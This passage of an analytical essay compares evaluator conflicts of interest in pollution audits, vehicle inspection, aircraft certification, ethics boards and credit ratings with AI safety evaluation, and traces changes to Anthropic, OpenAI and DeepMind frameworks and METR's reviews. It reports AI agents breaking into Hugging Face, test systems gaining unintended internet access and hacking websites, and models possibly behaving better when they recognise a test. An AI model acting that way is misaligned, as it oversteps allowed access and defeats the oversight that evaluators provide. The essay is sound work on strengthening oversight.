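Near the end, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old arrangement, where auditors had no reason to expect it. Those auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particles in chimney smoke, they reported 93% of plants as compliant, but the re-checks found 59% over the limit. 73% of the auditors' figures fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the re-checks. If this cluster had arisen because plants cleaned up only as far as the law required, or because the regulator set the limit where most plants already were, the re-checks would have shown it too.

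Under the new arrangement, the rate of false compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Several audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once reported more violations at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. This suggests that the arrangement mattered more than the honesty of particular auditors. Some false reporting continued in the new group, where 39% of the auditors' particle readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

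Plants in the new group also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the old group. The drop was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was indistinguishable from zero. A few very dirty plants in the old group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, though they had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

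The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. More truthful verdicts changed behaviour where a serious penalty was likely.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, and their sample was too small to test each part alone. Nobody can therefore tell from the experiment how much random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee and the re-checks each contributed to the improvement. The accuracy bonus began a year later than the rest, and reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began. That suggests the bonus helped, but the comparison is over time and was not randomised.

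Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. Without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still win business. The reasoning is persuasive, but anyone who adopts only one part is relying on it rather than on the experimental result. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues note that re-checkers might eventually begin to collude with auditors.

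The auditors in the Gujarat experiment had no say over the pollution limits. The experiment shows that financial dependence can distort measurement even when someone else sets the criterion, so a precise limit is not enough protection when the overseen party hires the person who takes the reading. It cannot show whether letting the auditors set the limits would have made the problem worse.

### Competition among vehicle inspectors

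Vehicle inspectors also work to limits that governments set. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million emissions tests from more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed vehicles at higher rates and were more likely to lose customers whose vehicles they failed. The higher pass rates alone would be weak evidence that competition causes leniency, because areas with many facilities may differ from others in other ways. But the loss of customers gives inspectors with nearby rivals a stronger motive to be lenient, since drivers who fail can take their next test elsewhere.

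Evidence from Chile supports the same explanation. Barahona, Montero and Skorin, in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, found misreporting as soon as a local vehicle inspection market had more than one firm. When the authorities gave each market to a single firm, approval rates fell and emissions dropped substantially and permanently, with no loss of service quality. Firms could still compete for the right to serve a market. The harm seems to come from letting vehicle owners choose among inspectors rather than from competition as such.

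Inspectors can also weaken the effect of a stricter rule. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder studied what happened when a state tightened its emissions limits. Over half of the vehicles that the new limit put at risk of failing passed immediately, and the distribution of results dropped abruptly at the threshold. Inspectors had enough discretion over the measurements that tightening the limit did much less than the written rule suggested.

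### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Evaluators have more to interpret in aircraft certification. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety requirements, but it lets selected employees of manufacturers such as Boeing make many of the findings that a design meets them. The manufacturer pays these employees, but they represent the FAA while they do this work.

Boeing 737 MAX crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. In both, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a single faulty sensor reading. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to independently assess Boeing's plan for certifying it. The panel also saw signs that Boeing had unduly pressured its own employees who acted for the FAA.

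In September 2020 the majority staff of the House transportation committee published a longer investigation. It described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Aircraft were usually certified on the assumption that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the session. The investigators also obtained a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of responding Boeing employees with delegated powers reported undue pressure.

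The FAA set the requirement, but whether Boeing met it depended largely on how fast a pilot would react, and the people with evidence about that worked for Boeing. A test team at an AI company is in a similar position when it decides whether 40 hacking puzzles represent a real attack. The FAA also depended on the company it oversaw for information, since its officials could not question a test they had never heard of.

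The case is good evidence of how delegated evaluation can go wrong, but one disaster cannot show how often it does. Nobody knows whether FAA staff would have caught the flaw if they had done all the work themselves. The inquiries also disagreed about delegation. A committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound, though it recommended improvements. Regulators had used forms of delegation for decades while flying became much safer.

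### An undercover test of research ethics boards

Before researchers try a new drug or device on people, an ethics board, called an institutional review board in the United States, has to approve the study. Federal rules set a general requirement to weigh the risks to participants against the benefits, and each board decides how to apply it to a particular study. Some boards are commercial companies that charge for their reviews.

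*Human Subjects Research* (2009) describes an undercover test of this system by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. GAO investigators set up fictitious companies, forged documents and invented a medical device. The device was meant to help women heal after surgery, and the investigators deliberately gave it several features that official guidance lists as signs of significant risk, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. They then sent a plan for a trial of the device to three real commercial ethics boards.

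Two boards rejected it, and a member of one called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". ProPublica reported that the third, Coast IRB in Colorado, judged it "probably pretty safe" and approved it unanimously. The Food and Drug Administration later found that Coast had broken several rules and had not carried out the robust review that approval required. The investigators also invented an ethics board and applied to the Department of Health and Human Services to have it recognised, and the department accepted the application.

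An undercover test has a great advantage over ordinary records because the investigators know the right answer in advance. Outsiders can argue for years over whether the approval of a real trial was reasonable, but this approval was a false pass because the investigators had designed the test so that the right answer was rejection.

However, the test covered only three boards, and one approval out of three is compatible with a true rate of false approvals anywhere between about 1% and 91%. The test also cannot show whether Coast's members wanted the sponsor's business or read the file badly, and these problems would need different remedies. The other two commercial boards had the same kind of financial interest and emphatically rejected the study, so fees do not make every board lenient.

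Repeating the exercise on a larger scale would have answered some of this. Ordinary oversight remained thin. GAO reported in 2023 that the United States had about 2,300 boards and that one of the federal agencies responsible aimed to make only three or four routine inspections a year, a rate at which that agency alone would need at least 575 years to visit them all.

### Credit ratings, where the evaluator wrote the standard

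Credit rating agencies are the closest parallel to an AI evaluator that defines its own pass criterion. They built the models, set the maximum chance of default for each grade, and could assign a different grade from the one the model produced. The clearest evidence concerns collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of loans or bonds whose income is sold in slices. Holders of the top slice are paid first, so that slice can be rated AAA, the highest grade, even when the underlying loans are poor.

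An agency usually estimates how much of the pool might be lost in a very bad case. One agency's standard for a seven-year AAA rating was a 0.08% chance of loss. If the model estimates a 0.08% chance that the pool will lose more than 30% of its value, the other 70% can be rated AAA. The issuer wants the AAA slice to be as large as possible because investors accept a lower return on it.

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and compared the share of each deal that a leading rating agency rated AAA with the share its model allowed. The agency often rated more of the deal AAA than the model allowed, which favoured the issuer. In a 2009 draft of the paper, the average adjustment was 12.1 percentage points of the deal, and 84% of adjustments were upward. The agency added 27 points where the model allowed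 the least AAA, about 43% of the deal on average, but almost nothing where the model allowed about 85%. As a result, very different deals ended up with AAA shares of a similar size.

The agency also failed to apply its own standard. Before April 2007, 91.2% of its AAA-rated CDOs met only the default rate it had set for AA, the next grade down. Given both departures, the average AAA slice had only enough protection for a BBB rating, near the bottom of what investors consider safe. According to the draft, most new deals met the stated AAA standard from about April 2007, but the agency kept reviewing older deals by the looser one.

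Agencies said openly that committees made the final decision and considered factors outside the model, such as the experience of the CDO's manager or insurance against losses. Griffin and Tang checked the factors they could measure and found that these did little to explain the adjustments. Deals with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. If the committees had been correcting the model with better information, those deals should have been downgraded no more severely than the others.

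The study covers a single agency and cannot show anyone's motives. In October 2008 the president of Standard & Poor's told Congress that the Securities and Exchange Commission had found no evidence that his firm had lowered its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang accept in their draft that the commission examined over two million emails and found little beyond a few embarrassing ones. The pattern appeared when researchers compared hundreds of verdicts with the agency's own written rule. People looking for drift may do better to ask for verdicts and written rules than for correspondence.

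In a second paper, *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang compared two divisions of one agency that used the same model. The ratings division dealt with the banks and helped bring in business. The surveillance division monitored each CDO after its sale. For 355 CDOs with a surveillance report within 180 days of the rating, the surveillance analysts assumed defaults were more likely to happen together and graded the underlying assets about a third of a notch lower than the ratings division did. Their estimates implied about 5% more risk overall.

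Changes in the asset pool, the time between the two reports and the market's troubles in 2007 did not explain the gap. The more pessimistic estimates also predicted later downgrades. The difference in assumptions about joint defaults was near zero at first and grew between 2005 and 2007, so this is one of the few pieces of evidence of gradual drift and not just constant leniency.

Surveillance was in effect a re-check of the agency's ratings. Using the surveillance estimates, Griffin and Tang found that 19.7% of the CDOs had at least one AAA slice that failed the agency's own test for the grade, and the agency had not downgraded those slices by the time of the surveillance report. Having independent-minded analysts at the agency did not help investors, because nobody had to respond to them.

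Competition seems to have made credit ratings worse. Moody's and Standard & Poor's had long dominated the market when a third agency, Fitch, gained market share. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as competition from Fitch increased, the two older agencies' ratings rose, became less closely related to market yields, and predicted default less well. Fitch did not expand at random, so other changes in the same markets may have contributed, and Becker and Milbourn offer several possible explanations.

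Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that CDO slices rated AAA by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's defaulted more often than slices rated AAA by only one of them. If shopping among honest agencies were the whole explanation, the slices with two AAA ratings should have been safer. The result fits better with agencies relaxing their own judgement to match a rival's.

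### Evidence that auditors resist pressure

Financial auditors also depend on the companies they judge, but several studies have found no sign that larger fees make them more lenient. The studies examined going-concern opinions, which warn that a company may not survive the coming year. Companies dislike these warnings, so an auditor who wanted to please a client would issue fewer of them.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, tested whether auditors who earned more from a client for other services, such as consulting, were less likely to issue a going-concern warning. They found no significant link between warnings and fees for other services, audit fees or total fees, and the result held under different statistical methods. *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies*, a study of manufacturers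 in financial difficulty, also found no link between fees for other services and warnings. However, companies that paid higher audit fees were more likely to get a warning, perhaps because riskier companies take more work to audit.

These results count against any simple claim that money from the overseen party corrupts judgement. But the company chose and paid the auditor in every case, so the studies compare larger fees with smaller ones and cannot show what an auditor would do if someone else paid. Going-concern opinions are also rare and drastic, and leniency may show up in smaller decisions first. Studies that use other measures, such as how often a company only just meets analysts' forecasts, have produced mixed results.

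Auditors and rating agencies may differ because their chances of exposure differ. When a company fails, everyone can see within a year or so whether its auditor gave a warning, and shareholders may sue. DeFond and colleagues think litigation and lost reputation would hurt an auditor more than leniency would help it. A buyer of a CDO had no comparable signal until the whole market collapsed. In Gujarat, the regulator could strike off dishonest auditors but treated reviewing their reports as a formality, and false reporting was routine. Even there, Duflo and colleagues saw some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

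### What carries over to AI and what does not

The finding most applicable to AI evaluation is that the same evaluator can behave differently when the arrangement changes. Gujarat's audit firms reported more truthfully under a different arrangement, without needing better people. Two divisions of a rating agency reached different answers with the same model, partly because one of them had to keep the banks happy. Someone setting up an AI evaluation should therefore give more weight to who chooses, pays and checks the evaluator than to assurances about integrity.

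The remedies are less certain to work as well for AI evaluators. Many auditors in Gujarat were apparently inventing numbers, and someone who knowingly invents numbers can stop when the risk of being caught rises. The threat of re-checks would do less to deter an AI evaluator who sincerely believes a lenient verdict, though the re-checks could still find the error.

AI also offers very few cases to learn from. Suppose five developers each release four models a year, giving 20 verdicts annually, and a new arrangement cuts false passes from 29% to 5%, about as sharply as in Gujarat. Researchers would need roughly 40 verdicts under each arrangement, or 80 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting even this large an effect. Collecting them would take four years, during which the models and the tests would have changed several times. Designers of AI oversight will mostly have to borrow evidence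 from other fields, or use planted cases with known answers, as GAO did.

A re-check also needs a reliable reading to compare with the first one. The engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same equipment, so a large and consistent gap between readings pointed to a false report. But two honest teams testing the same AI model can easily get different scores just because they use different elicitation methods. Until those methods become more standardized, a gap between two evaluators' scores will be weak evidence against either.

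Griffin and Tang could measure the rating agency's adjustments only because the agency's model had produced a number before a committee changed it. If an AI evaluator reaches its verdict by general judgement and never records what result its tests alone would have given, outsiders cannot measure its adjustments, which could be as large as the rating agency's without being detectable in the data.

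Qualified evaluators are scarce too. In its first year, the Gujarat experiment used 42 audit firms and separate colleges to re-check their work. Only a few organisations have the skills to evaluate frontier AI, and several of them are specialised, so a random draw could easily assign a biosecurity group to a hacking test. Training more evaluators would ease the shortage, but the evidence from vehicle inspections and credit ratings suggests that it would not make evaluations stricter if developers can choose their evaluator.

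The largest difference between these fields and AI evaluation may be how evaluators' mistakes come to light. Rating agencies began downgrading CDOs on a large scale in August 2007, and by July 2009 only about 37% of the AAA ratings in Griffin and Tang's sample were still AAA. The first 737 MAX crash came less than 18 months after the aircraft entered service. In both cases, events eventually exposed the evaluators' mistakes, but only after terrible harm. An AI model with a dangerous ability may do no visible harm for years, and meanwhile the evaluator that passed it would build up a record of passes that looks exactly like a record of good judgement.

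## Judging changes to AI companies' own thresholds

Griffin and Tang could show that a rating agency had departed from its own standard because they had hundreds of verdicts to compare with it. AI companies issue far fewer verdicts and often rewrite the standard, so anyone checking whether a company's pass criterion has drifted has to begin with how that criterion has changed over time.

1. Collect every version of the safety framework, with its effective date, its change log and any post that announced it.
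2. For each change, copy out the old and new wording side by side.
3. Note who proposed and approved the change, and what reason they gave.
4. Note whether a model was then close to the line. Define "close" before looking, for example as a company having said that it found the threshold hard to rule out, or having applied the relevant safeguards within 60 days.
5. Class the change as tightening, loosening or clarifying.

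The last step, classifying the change, needs a test because companies tend to call their changes clarifications. A change is a loosening if some model would have failed under the old wording but would pass under the new, and a tightening if some model would have passed but would now fail. It is a clarification if it alters no verdict on any reasonable reading of the old text. Two people should classify each change separately, preferably from texts with the dates removed, since anyone who knows that a release was a week away will find it hard to read the wording neutrally.

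Anthropic's summaries of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy leave some out, so finding them requires comparing the policy texts, which takes longer. The policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. In March 2025, the company stopped promising to define the tests for its next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. The change log in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes this change, but Anthropic's web page of policy updates omits it and describes the March 2025 version as "minor updates". *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an outside critique, identifies a change in the 2024 version that is missing even from the log. The original policy covered both theft and models that might copy themselves out of the company, but the 2024 version covered only security against theft.

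### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

The table applies the procedure to ten of Anthropic's changes. It has no column for the approver because the approver is nearly always the same. Since 2024 the chief executive and a designated officer have proposed changes, and the board has approved them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. ASL-3 is the set of protections Anthropic applies to models that could help people with basic training make biological or chemical weapons.

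| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full testing every six months instead of three | Short cycles led to rushed tests | Loosening | After the company had missed the old deadline by three days |
| 2.0 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Early warning of rapid progress | Tightening | No model known to be close |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels | Loosening | Two months before ASL-3 came into use |
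| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Theft by insiders adds little to the risk | Loosening | Eight days before ASL-3 came into use |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general pledge to hold back models that lack adequate safeguards | A lone pause could leave careless rivals in front | Loosening | Two weeks after the company called its AI research threshold hard to rule out |
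| 3.0 | Regular risk reports and a public safety roadmap | Accountability | Tightening | The same |
| 3.1, April 2026 | "Doubling" refers to AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording unclear | Disputed | Five weeks after version 3.0 |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None in the log | Tightening | Two days after METR sent in its review of a risk report |
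| 3.3, May 2026 | Threshold for novel biological weapons covers only AI that can replace scarce experts | Closer match to the threat | Probably loosening | Seven weeks before the cut-off date of the next risk report |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Steady progress does not count as acceleration, however much of it is due to AI | The threshold is meant to catch runaway progress | Disputed | One week before the same cut-off date |

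Anthropic's argument for the May 2025 change was plausible, but the timing was suspicious. The security standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. It argued that weapons misuse was more likely to come from many users getting round a model's safeguards than from an employee stealing the model. That argument did not depend on anything the company had just learned, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 protections eight days after the change. However, a company may look closely at a standard only when it is about to apply it, and find real faults in it then. To judge whether that happened here, an outsider would want to know whether anyone had raised the problem before the release date was set, and whether the company could have met the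 old standard.

Version 3.0 made the largest change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In Version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay only in certain circumstances. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors have strong safety measures, it will match those measures. It may still pause at other times.

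Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It added that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company also cited the speed of AI development and the lack of federal agreement on regulation.

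Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is hard to class as drift or as a justified revision. The company changed its mind about which risk to count, from the risk its own models pose to the risk from the whole industry, without new evidence that its models were safer. A disinterested expert might accept that change, but would want evidence that pausing would do more harm than good, and Anthropic was arguing against a pause that it would have had to make itself. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company for announcing the change openly and in advance, but argues that it broke promises other people had relied on and so made later promises by any developer harder to trust.

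### Two rewordings of one threshold

Anthropic reworded its AI research threshold twice in just over three months, and several duties in its policy depend on that threshold. A model that crosses it is "highly capable", and Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report that covers such a model and has significant redactions. For other reports, it must get one only if the Trust asks. Two of Anthropic's three promises about competitors, the ones that commit it to delay, also apply only to highly capable models. A small change to the threshold can therefore determine whether an outside review is required automatically or only at the Trust's request.

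A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also crosses the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation of research as a plausible main cause. Anthropic defines double the rate as two years' compounded gains in one year. If developers normally get a ninefold gain in a year, from three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, double the rate would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

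Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic thought readers could take this to mean either doubled progress or doubled productivity, and in version 3.1 it chose progress. Its updates page said this did not significantly change the policy's substance, but its change log acknowledged "some substantive changes". The choice matters a great deal because doubling researchers' effort usually less than doubles progress, since experiments also need computing power. By late 2026, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model were estimating that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Such self-reports are unreliable, but under the productivity reading Anthropic would have had great difficulty denying that it had crossed the threshold. The revision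 changed nothing for readers who had always taken the phrase to mean doubled progress.

The July rewording also clarified whether AI meets the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown. Suppose that without AI tools, progress would have fallen to half its usual rate because new ideas were getting harder to find, and that AI tools brought it back to the usual rate. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but the trend would look flat. Anthropic decided that this does not meet the threshold, because the threshold is meant to detect self-reinforcing progress.

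If the only aim is to catch runaway progress, a disinterested expert could well agree. But in the same policy, Anthropic worries that at this threshold AI systems might do much of the research and analysis behind its risk assessments, and might be able to manipulate the evidence. That danger depends on how much of the work AI does, and a flat trend does not reduce it. Anthropic did disclose both threshold changes near the front of its *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, so readers at least knew that it was judging its models by new wording.

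### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. In the new version, it stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category and reduced four risk levels to two, High and Critical. It also added a clause that allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

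This is a loosening by the test above, since a model could now pass with weaker safeguards. The conditions limit the loosening, but OpenAI decides whether they are met. Two months before publishing the new framework, OpenAI wrote that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats. It released o3 the day after publishing the framework.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Axios reported that the company would rewrite its safety rules. The log should include an announcement like this, with the direction of the change left blank until someone can compare the new text with the old. Companies often tighten their rules after an accident, but they may also use the revision to drop requirements they found inconvenient. Each changed requirement needs its own entry, because a single entry for the whole revision would hide the dropped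 ones.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. In February the company added recommended security levels for each threshold and a section on models that deceive their developers. It also dropped a separate threshold for models that can acquire resources and act on their own, and warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In September it added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its safety reviews to some internal uses of models. It also said it had sharpened its definitions of the existing thresholds, which could mean that it loosened or tightened them.

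Within about a year, all three companies made their rules depend partly on what competitors do. Each can justify this by the fact that one careful developer cannot make an industry safe. But a company that relaxes its rules in response to a competitor could give the next company a reason to do the same. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the other developer slows this process but does not prevent it.

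### Counting the direction of changes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a log of this kind records 14 changes to a framework, of which 9 loosened the rule, 2 tightened it and 3 clarified it. A sign test excludes the clarifications and gives the probability that at least 9 of the other 11 would loosen the rule if each were equally likely to go either way. Of the 2¹¹ = 2,048 equally likely sequences, 55 contain nine loosenings, 11 contain ten and one contains eleven, so the probability is 67 in 2,048, or about 3%.

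That would be good evidence of a bias towards leniency only if we made assumptions that the histories above do not support. The next table shows what happens to the same invented record when those assumptions fail.

| Treatment of the invented record | Loosenings | Chance of that many or more |
|---|---|---|
| As logged | 9 of 11 | 3% |
| Five loosenings came from one decision and count once | 5 of 7 | 23% |
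| Two loosenings were really clarifications | 7 of 9 | 9% |
| One loosening was really a tightening | 8 of 11 | 11% |
| Honest revisers loosen 70% of the time | 9 of 11 | 31% |

A count of changes is least reliable when the changes are linked. Anthropic rewrote its whole policy for version 3.0, largely because of one argument about competitors. A reader could count half a dozen changes in that rewrite, but they would not be independent pieces of evidence.

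Disagreement over how to classify a change matters almost as much. In 2024, Anthropic replaced prespecified tests with a duty to show that its models were far enough from a threshold. It gave up a fixed standard but also took on the burden of proof. Reasonable people could code that as a loosening, a tightening, or two separate changes, one of each kind.

The assumption that honest revisions loosen thresholds half the time is also doubtful. Anthropic said it set an early threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own partly to have some threshold while it learned more, and later found the level too low to justify ASL-3 protections. If drafters of new rules err on the side of caution, honest revisions will mostly loosen them, and anyone testing against a 50% rate would mistake learning for drift.

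The count also gives a change to a footnote the same weight as a change to the pledge to pause. A company could tighten ten reporting rules, drop its only pledge to pause, and still count as stricter under the test.

Closeness to the threshold is more informative than closeness to a release date, provided that the reader decides what counts as close before looking at the log. Drift should show up as loosenings bunched just before releases. But a company that releases six major models a year spends 180 days, about half the year, within 30 days before a release, so about half of its changes would fall there by chance.

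### When every model passes the test

A company can leave its criterion unchanged and still pass models on weaker evidence. This happens most easily when tests saturate, meaning that models solve so many of the tasks that the score no longer separates moderately capable models from very capable ones. If the invented company's next model solves 39 of its 40 hacking tasks, the company knows that the model is good at such tasks, but not whether it falls just short of the dangerous ability or far exceeds it. A test that models pass can't rule out the ability, so the company has to write harder tests, which takes time, or rely on somebody's judgement.

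Anthropic reached this point in early 2026. Most of its tests of autonomous work had saturated by the time it assessed Claude Opus 4.6. It admitted that ruling out its AI research threshold now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". For its February risk report, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. The central question was whether the model could do an entry-level researcher's job within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

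METR reviewed that part of the report and published the result on 8 May 2026. It had several objections to the survey.

- The lowest answer that staff could give was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All of them could have put the chance at 40%, and the result would have looked the same.
- The survey's title and wording suggested that its purpose was to rule the threshold out. One table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".
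- Five of the 16 at first gave an answer other than "Unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to ask what they had meant, but not the people whose answers implied low risk.
- METR's own experiments with software developers had shown that people judge AI's effect on their work poorly.

METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that anyone had pressed staff hard. But the follow-up could only move respondents away from the inconvenient side, where nearly a third of them had started. A search for leaked answers is one-sided in the same way if it covers only the tasks that a model has solved.

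Anthropic also made an error in reporting the survey results. It said that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five never answered the question directly. The correct summary was that 15 people thought the model probably did not meet the threshold and one had not said.

METR also criticised the argument around the survey. Anthropic had reasoned that the risk was very low because the model could not fully automate AI research. But progress might still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. Anthropic had also given no argument for its assumption that danger would appear in AI research before fields such as biology.

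METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and months of public use had shown no sign of the model automating research. That was a sensible way to reach a view in May, but it means that the best evidence for the February verdict did not exist in February. A company that releases models on this basis will be wrong once a model is capable enough to pose the risk.

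### Reviews and responses

METR sent Anthropic two versions of the May review. The original assessed the risk report as published, and the updated one allowed for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. The updated version dropped one significant objection and one minor one, mainly because Anthropic was going to correct the account of the missing answer. METR kept its conclusion and its other objections to the survey, and recommended that people read the original. Keeping both versions lets readers see how a company has met criticism, which in this case was mostly by changing a sentence rather than its analysis.

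The May review was the harshest in a series. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's case that the risk of sabotage by two earlier models was "very low but not negligible". In March 2026, METR agreed with the same rating for Claude Opus 4.6 but found several supporting claims weak. It was particularly concerned that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. In that review too, weeks of public use without a major incident had made METR more confident than the report alone would have.

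Anthropic's next risk report, in August, covered its models up to 15 July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated. The report did contain more numbers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights a test of how far models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, on which Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 50.3%, and an unreleased model called Model 2 62.8%. Anthropic's policy contains no figure to compare these scores with. In the policy, Anthropic wrote that it could not yet specify in advance which evaluations would decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

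METR reviewed the new report in two parts. According to METR's *Updates*, its review of the section on misalignment, the risk that AI systems act against their developers' intentions, came out on 20 October. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. It also thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold at the time.

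A longer METR investigation, published the same day, estimated that scores on Anthropic's own capability index had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The estimate is just below Anthropic's threshold of double the earlier rate, and the interval includes values above and below that threshold.

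These figures neither establish a doubling nor rule one out, so the verdict again depended on the burden of proof. The baseline also matters, because the policy compares the current rate with progress made without significant help from AI. If AI was already speeding up research a little before October 2025, the true ratio is higher than 1.9. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report alongside the policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

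Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the company had redacted a lot and so made METR's work harder to check, and promised an analysis of where Anthropic stood relative to its policy.

According to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing, the company did not claim to be near the threshold in a draft share prospectus on 26 October. A week later, it warned in an amended version that it might imminently meet the threshold, that it had noticed such an acceleration in the past only after the fact, and that it might rewrite the policy. On 10 November, five days after METR's review, it stated in another amendment that it had met the threshold.

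Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based its determination that it had crossed the threshold on future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on any current model. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, but the automatic duty to get an outside review applies when a risk report covers a highly capable *model*. On a literal reading, a company can therefore declare that it has crossed the threshold without having any model that triggers the duty.

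### Verdicts against the company's interest

If standards have drifted in a company's favor, verdicts should tend to suit the company. Verdicts that harm the company are therefore evidence against drift, and the greater the harm, the stronger the evidence.

In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to Mowshowitz, the company's detailed claims supported "very low", but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. A company looking for the most comfortable answer it could defend would have kept the old rating. However, the change had few consequences for the company, since the policy attaches no fixed duty to it, and there were reasons to raise the rating further. Mowshowitz notes that AI systems under test had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions, and hacked real websites in three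 incidents, before a retrospective review discovered this. He doubts that a company that missed this can be confident its monitoring would catch a misaligned model.

OpenAI made a more expensive decision on 1 September, when it classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. It could have classed the model as High instead, and the evidence was probably uncertain enough that outsiders would have struggled to prove otherwise. The company limited the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, which meant giving up some customers. But it began to release a restricted version two days later. A company can be strict about whether a model crosses a threshold but lenient about the safeguards it then requires. A log of the thresholds alone would miss that, so the required safeguards need the same line-by-line comparison.

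Anthropic's November determination carries more weight than its August rating because it was an admission about the most important threshold in its policy. But the company made it in a prospectus, where investors could sue it for leaving out something important, and just after an outside evaluator had published figures that supported the same conclusion. The determination is therefore better evidence that outside pressure works than that a company would have reached the same verdict without it.

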